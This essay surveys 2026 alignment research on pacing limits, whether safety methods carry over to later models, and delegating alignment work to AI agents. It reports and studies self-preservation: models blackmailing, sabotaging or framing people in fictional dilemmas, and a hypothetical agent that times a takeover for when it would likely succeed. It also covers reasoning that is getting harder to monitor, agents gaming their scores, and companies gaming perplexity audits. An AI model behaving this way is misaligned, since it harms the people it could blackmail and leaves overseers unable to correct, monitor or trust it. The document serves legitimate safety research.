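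*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that post-training alone might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. It also shows how companies could cheat. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite as soon as the test data contained a Z. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

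A temporary limit might also delay progress by less time than it lasts. Suppose the agency threshold is four years away and companies stop training better predictors for one year. If they spend that year improving their algorithms and buying chips, they could use both at once when the limit ends, return to the old trend and still reach the threshold after four years. If they stopped that preparation too, the threshold would move back by a full year. Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on algorithmic progress as well. They would still welcome a limit on training alone, because it would provide some extra time now and people could improve the rules later.

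Rules written for one way of building AI can also become outdated. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI assumed progress would come from scaling up pre-training, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning. Pre-training has continued to yield gains since then, as OpenAI's losses show, but much of o3's progress came from other methods. A new kind of AI would be harder to regulate. Byrnes estimates that once its method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and an agreement among a few large companies wouldn't bind most of them.

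## Whether safety work on early systems carries over to later ones

A critic who wants people to work on the systems that developers actually build also has to expect that work to carry over to later systems. Even if the first AIs to automate research run mostly on habit and people manage to make them safe, the same methods may fail on their successors, which may plan further ahead and choose more consistently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

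Early success could carry over in two ways. Safety methods might keep working with small adjustments as AI improves, or early systems might do the alignment research that later ones require.

### Progress in small steps

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on the "approximate continuity assumption" that general AI capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each new system, see where the methods begin to fail and fix them before AI becomes much more capable. The methods then don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. The plan still requires foresight, and wider safety margins where improvements are harder to predict.

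The assumption is compatible with AI improving very quickly from year to year. If effective compute grew much faster than it does now, people would have less time to study each new system, but each tenfold increase would still bring only a moderate gain in ability.

Steven Byrnes's forecast directly conflicts with the assumption, because he expects a new kind of AI to become enormously more capable with very little research effort. Developers would have few intermediate systems on which to test and adjust their methods.

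Behavior can also change suddenly while ability rises smoothly. For example, an ideal agent might value a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.6. It would cooperate while its chance of success was below 60% and attempt a takeover once the chance was higher. Tests run when its chance was 20%, 40% or 55% would all show it cooperating. A less consistent system with the same values might attempt a takeover in one run in a thousand while its chance was still 40%, and people who ran it millions of times would probably notice. So early systems may give warnings that a more nearly ideal successor would not, and people could become too confident that they can catch problems early.

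At least one safety method, checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, is already losing some of its value. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity instead, though it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. So far, this fits DeepMind's assumption fairly well, since the old method has weakened over several models and developers noticed and started on a replacement.

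### Training that reached new situations

Developers train every new model, so a training method carries over only if it works on each one. It also has to affect how the model behaves in situations the training didn't include, because nobody can list all the situations a more capable system will encounter.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the AI learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved:

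| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also improved in a broader automated audit, where it did better than both models trained on test-like dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can stop the test from detecting a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

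They suspect that the original misbehavior came from a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

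The documents' benefits also persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it. Anthropic has applied the methods to its production models since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence about how well they work as models grow. The break-ins of 2026 happened after Anthropic had adopted the methods, so good behavior in the fictional dilemmas did not guarantee good behavior in hacking exercises.

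In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same examples of good behavior, after first training them on different documents about the values they were supposed to have. The models could then generalize to different values. Examples of good behavior may therefore not determine what a model will do in a new situation, which is another reason for caution.

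By December 2026, Lindsey was writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, because some methods generalize much more broadly than others. Researchers currently find out which ones do by running tests, which they can do on the next model but not on a superintelligence that nobody has built.

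### Human character beyond human ability

Many of these methods give a model something like a good human character. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, AI assistants seem to become human-like by default, without developers having to work at it. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to imitate many characters, and later training mostly selects one of them.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts this account but argues that the approach will still fail for artificial superintelligence. The training text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate from a kind human. It would do this through huge amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which is very unlike the way people learn and reflect on their values. Because human values are complicated, such a different process would probably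 produce different ones.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no kind superintelligence to copy either, so the argument may count against almost any route to superintelligence. Another expected a model's motives to persist through training, because the model would never suddenly discover that it was superintelligent and have to guess how to behave. This commenter worried more about a character that had only seemed good and would stop pretending once it had enough power.

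A further reply was that reinforcement learning might select the luckiest choices of an ordinary, decent engineer. The amount of selection would then limit how far the engineer's character could change. If training selects behavior that the engineer would originally produce once in 1,000 attempts, it can make any behavior at most 1,000 times more likely. Harm that the engineer would do once in a million attempts could become as common as once in 1,000. But developers apply this selection repeatedly, so the limit soon becomes too loose to be reassuring.

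The argument against personas gives stronger support for the claim that values could drift than for any estimate of how fast. If each new generation of AI had a 2% chance of a serious change in its values, the chance of at least one such change over 20 generations would be 33%. If developers caught and repaired nine in ten of these changes, the chance of at least one going unrepaired would be about 4%. Small steps therefore help only if people can still detect problems in more capable models, which gets harder as they lose access to the models' reasoning.

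### Handing the research to AI

Another commenter on the same post suggested avoiding the problem by first building human-level AI safety researchers, whose characters would be well represented in the training text, and leaving most of the work on superintelligence to them.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith examines this plan in detail. His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research about as well as the best human researchers. He thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways, and he is especially interested in whether people can evaluate the AI's research.

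Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results could help people safely automate the research they can't evaluate this way. For example, AIs might develop a better lie detector, which people could test on models they had trained to lie. People could then use the detector on an AI arguing for a safety plan they couldn't test.

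Checkable problems are easier to delegate to AI for much the same reason that AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. A reliable score lets developers train AI on the task, lets the AI discard its own failures and lets people see when the AI is wrong, all of which would otherwise depend on someone's judgment.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an early success in using AI agents to research how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This is a small version of the problem people would face with AI more capable than themselves. On a scale where 0 means doing no better than the weak supervisor and 1 means matching a strong model trained on the correct answers, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, which cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

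### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and power-seeking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model on one chip for about 30 minutes and post the score where the others could see it.

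The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from each failure's three to five tests using a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of the scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6, but 0.9 and 0 give 0, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

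For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

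The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing its results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck raised it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Luck can't explain all of the improvement, though, given the success on unseen tests.

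In a test closer to what delegation would require, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65% could overstate how well it did.

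A monitor and a follow-up review found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent had rerun a method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. No method that Chen and colleagues reported depended on cheating. They hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they point out that some harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days. Agents like these would have no score to improve for an unknown failure, because there is no test for it.

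### Choosing between proposals

Much of alignment research is deciding what is worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the two proposals' ratings differed by at least two points and the raters felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences.

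The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, or about 55 of the 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky result more likely. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at general agentic work.

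The test sets a modest standard. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had used little effort too. Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before the discussions. Their preferences also don't prove which research would have been more useful. A model could score badly because it was right where the experts were wrong, but scores near chance are not evidence of this.

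Agents can also misunderstand what a score is for. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents often raised the score in ways that missed the point of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred changes, written up in dense jargon, and researchers who read the records often formed wrong impressions.

### Mistakes that agree with each other

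In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that delegating alignment research to AIs could end in disaster even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. In the plan they criticize, AIs build the case that each new generation is safe and gradually take over more of the research. Much of that work is what they call "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise, so people could receive a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong.

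The main difficulty is combining the evidence, because studies may share assumptions and methods, and the AIs doing the research may share weights and training data. Suppose a new AI has a dangerous flaw, and five studies each have a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. Now suppose that half of each study's 10% comes from the chance that one shared assumption is false, in which case all five miss the flaw. The chance that they all miss it is then about 5%. Each study's 10% estimate is still correct, but someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the chance that all five miss the flaw by a factor of about 5,000.

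Human researchers share assumptions too, but they can't produce thousands of studies in a week that all make the same mistake. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that people can measure AI's capabilities by things like revenue or electricity production, whereas they have to judge alignment for themselves. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, which alignment researchers may not be able to do. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate. If so, delegating research to AI would speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe.

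### Whether the early systems need the theory

If AI improves in small steps, early systems could align their successors without a theory of ideal agents. Chen and colleagues' agents needed a list of failures, a way to measure each one and permission to try many methods, but no such theory. Each generation would need similar tools to align the next.

The theory becomes more useful if there is a large jump between early and later systems, because people would have to trust a system before they could test anything similar. A theorem can cover agents that nobody has built. For example, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) analyzes when an agent that lets people shut it down in one environment will still do so in another. One version of the result covers every agent whose behavior is close enough to optimal, and another covers one particular way of behaving,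 however far from optimal. In both, a small enough change to the environment causes only a small loss of safety.

To see why, suppose an agent gets 10 points if it accepts shutdown and 9 if it resists. A change to the environment that shifts each value by less than half a point can't make resisting the better choice, but a larger change might. The theorems therefore support the idea that safety persists through small changes, but they assume the agent is already safe and concern changes to its surroundings. Someone would still have to show that replacing an AI with a much more capable successor counts as a small change, and it may not.

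AIs could probably prove many theorems like these, but judging whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real successor is a fuzzy task. It is much closer to what TASTE measures than to what AI has achieved in mathematics. Theorems that allow for imperfect agents, such as Li and Teng's results on approximate prediction, would require less of this judgment than theorems about AIXI, but someone would still have to estimate how imperfect the real system was.

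Theory could also help catch mistakes that several studies share. In the example of the five studies, a sixth that relied on the same assumption would leave the chance of missing the flaw at about 5%. A theoretical argument that didn't rely on it would cut the chance to about 2.5%, even if the argument missed half of all flaws. But if the same AIs chose the theory's definitions and designed the experiments, both could easily rely on the same assumption. So even a critic who plans to leave the theory to AI has a reason to want some people who understand agents well enough to question the theory's definitions.
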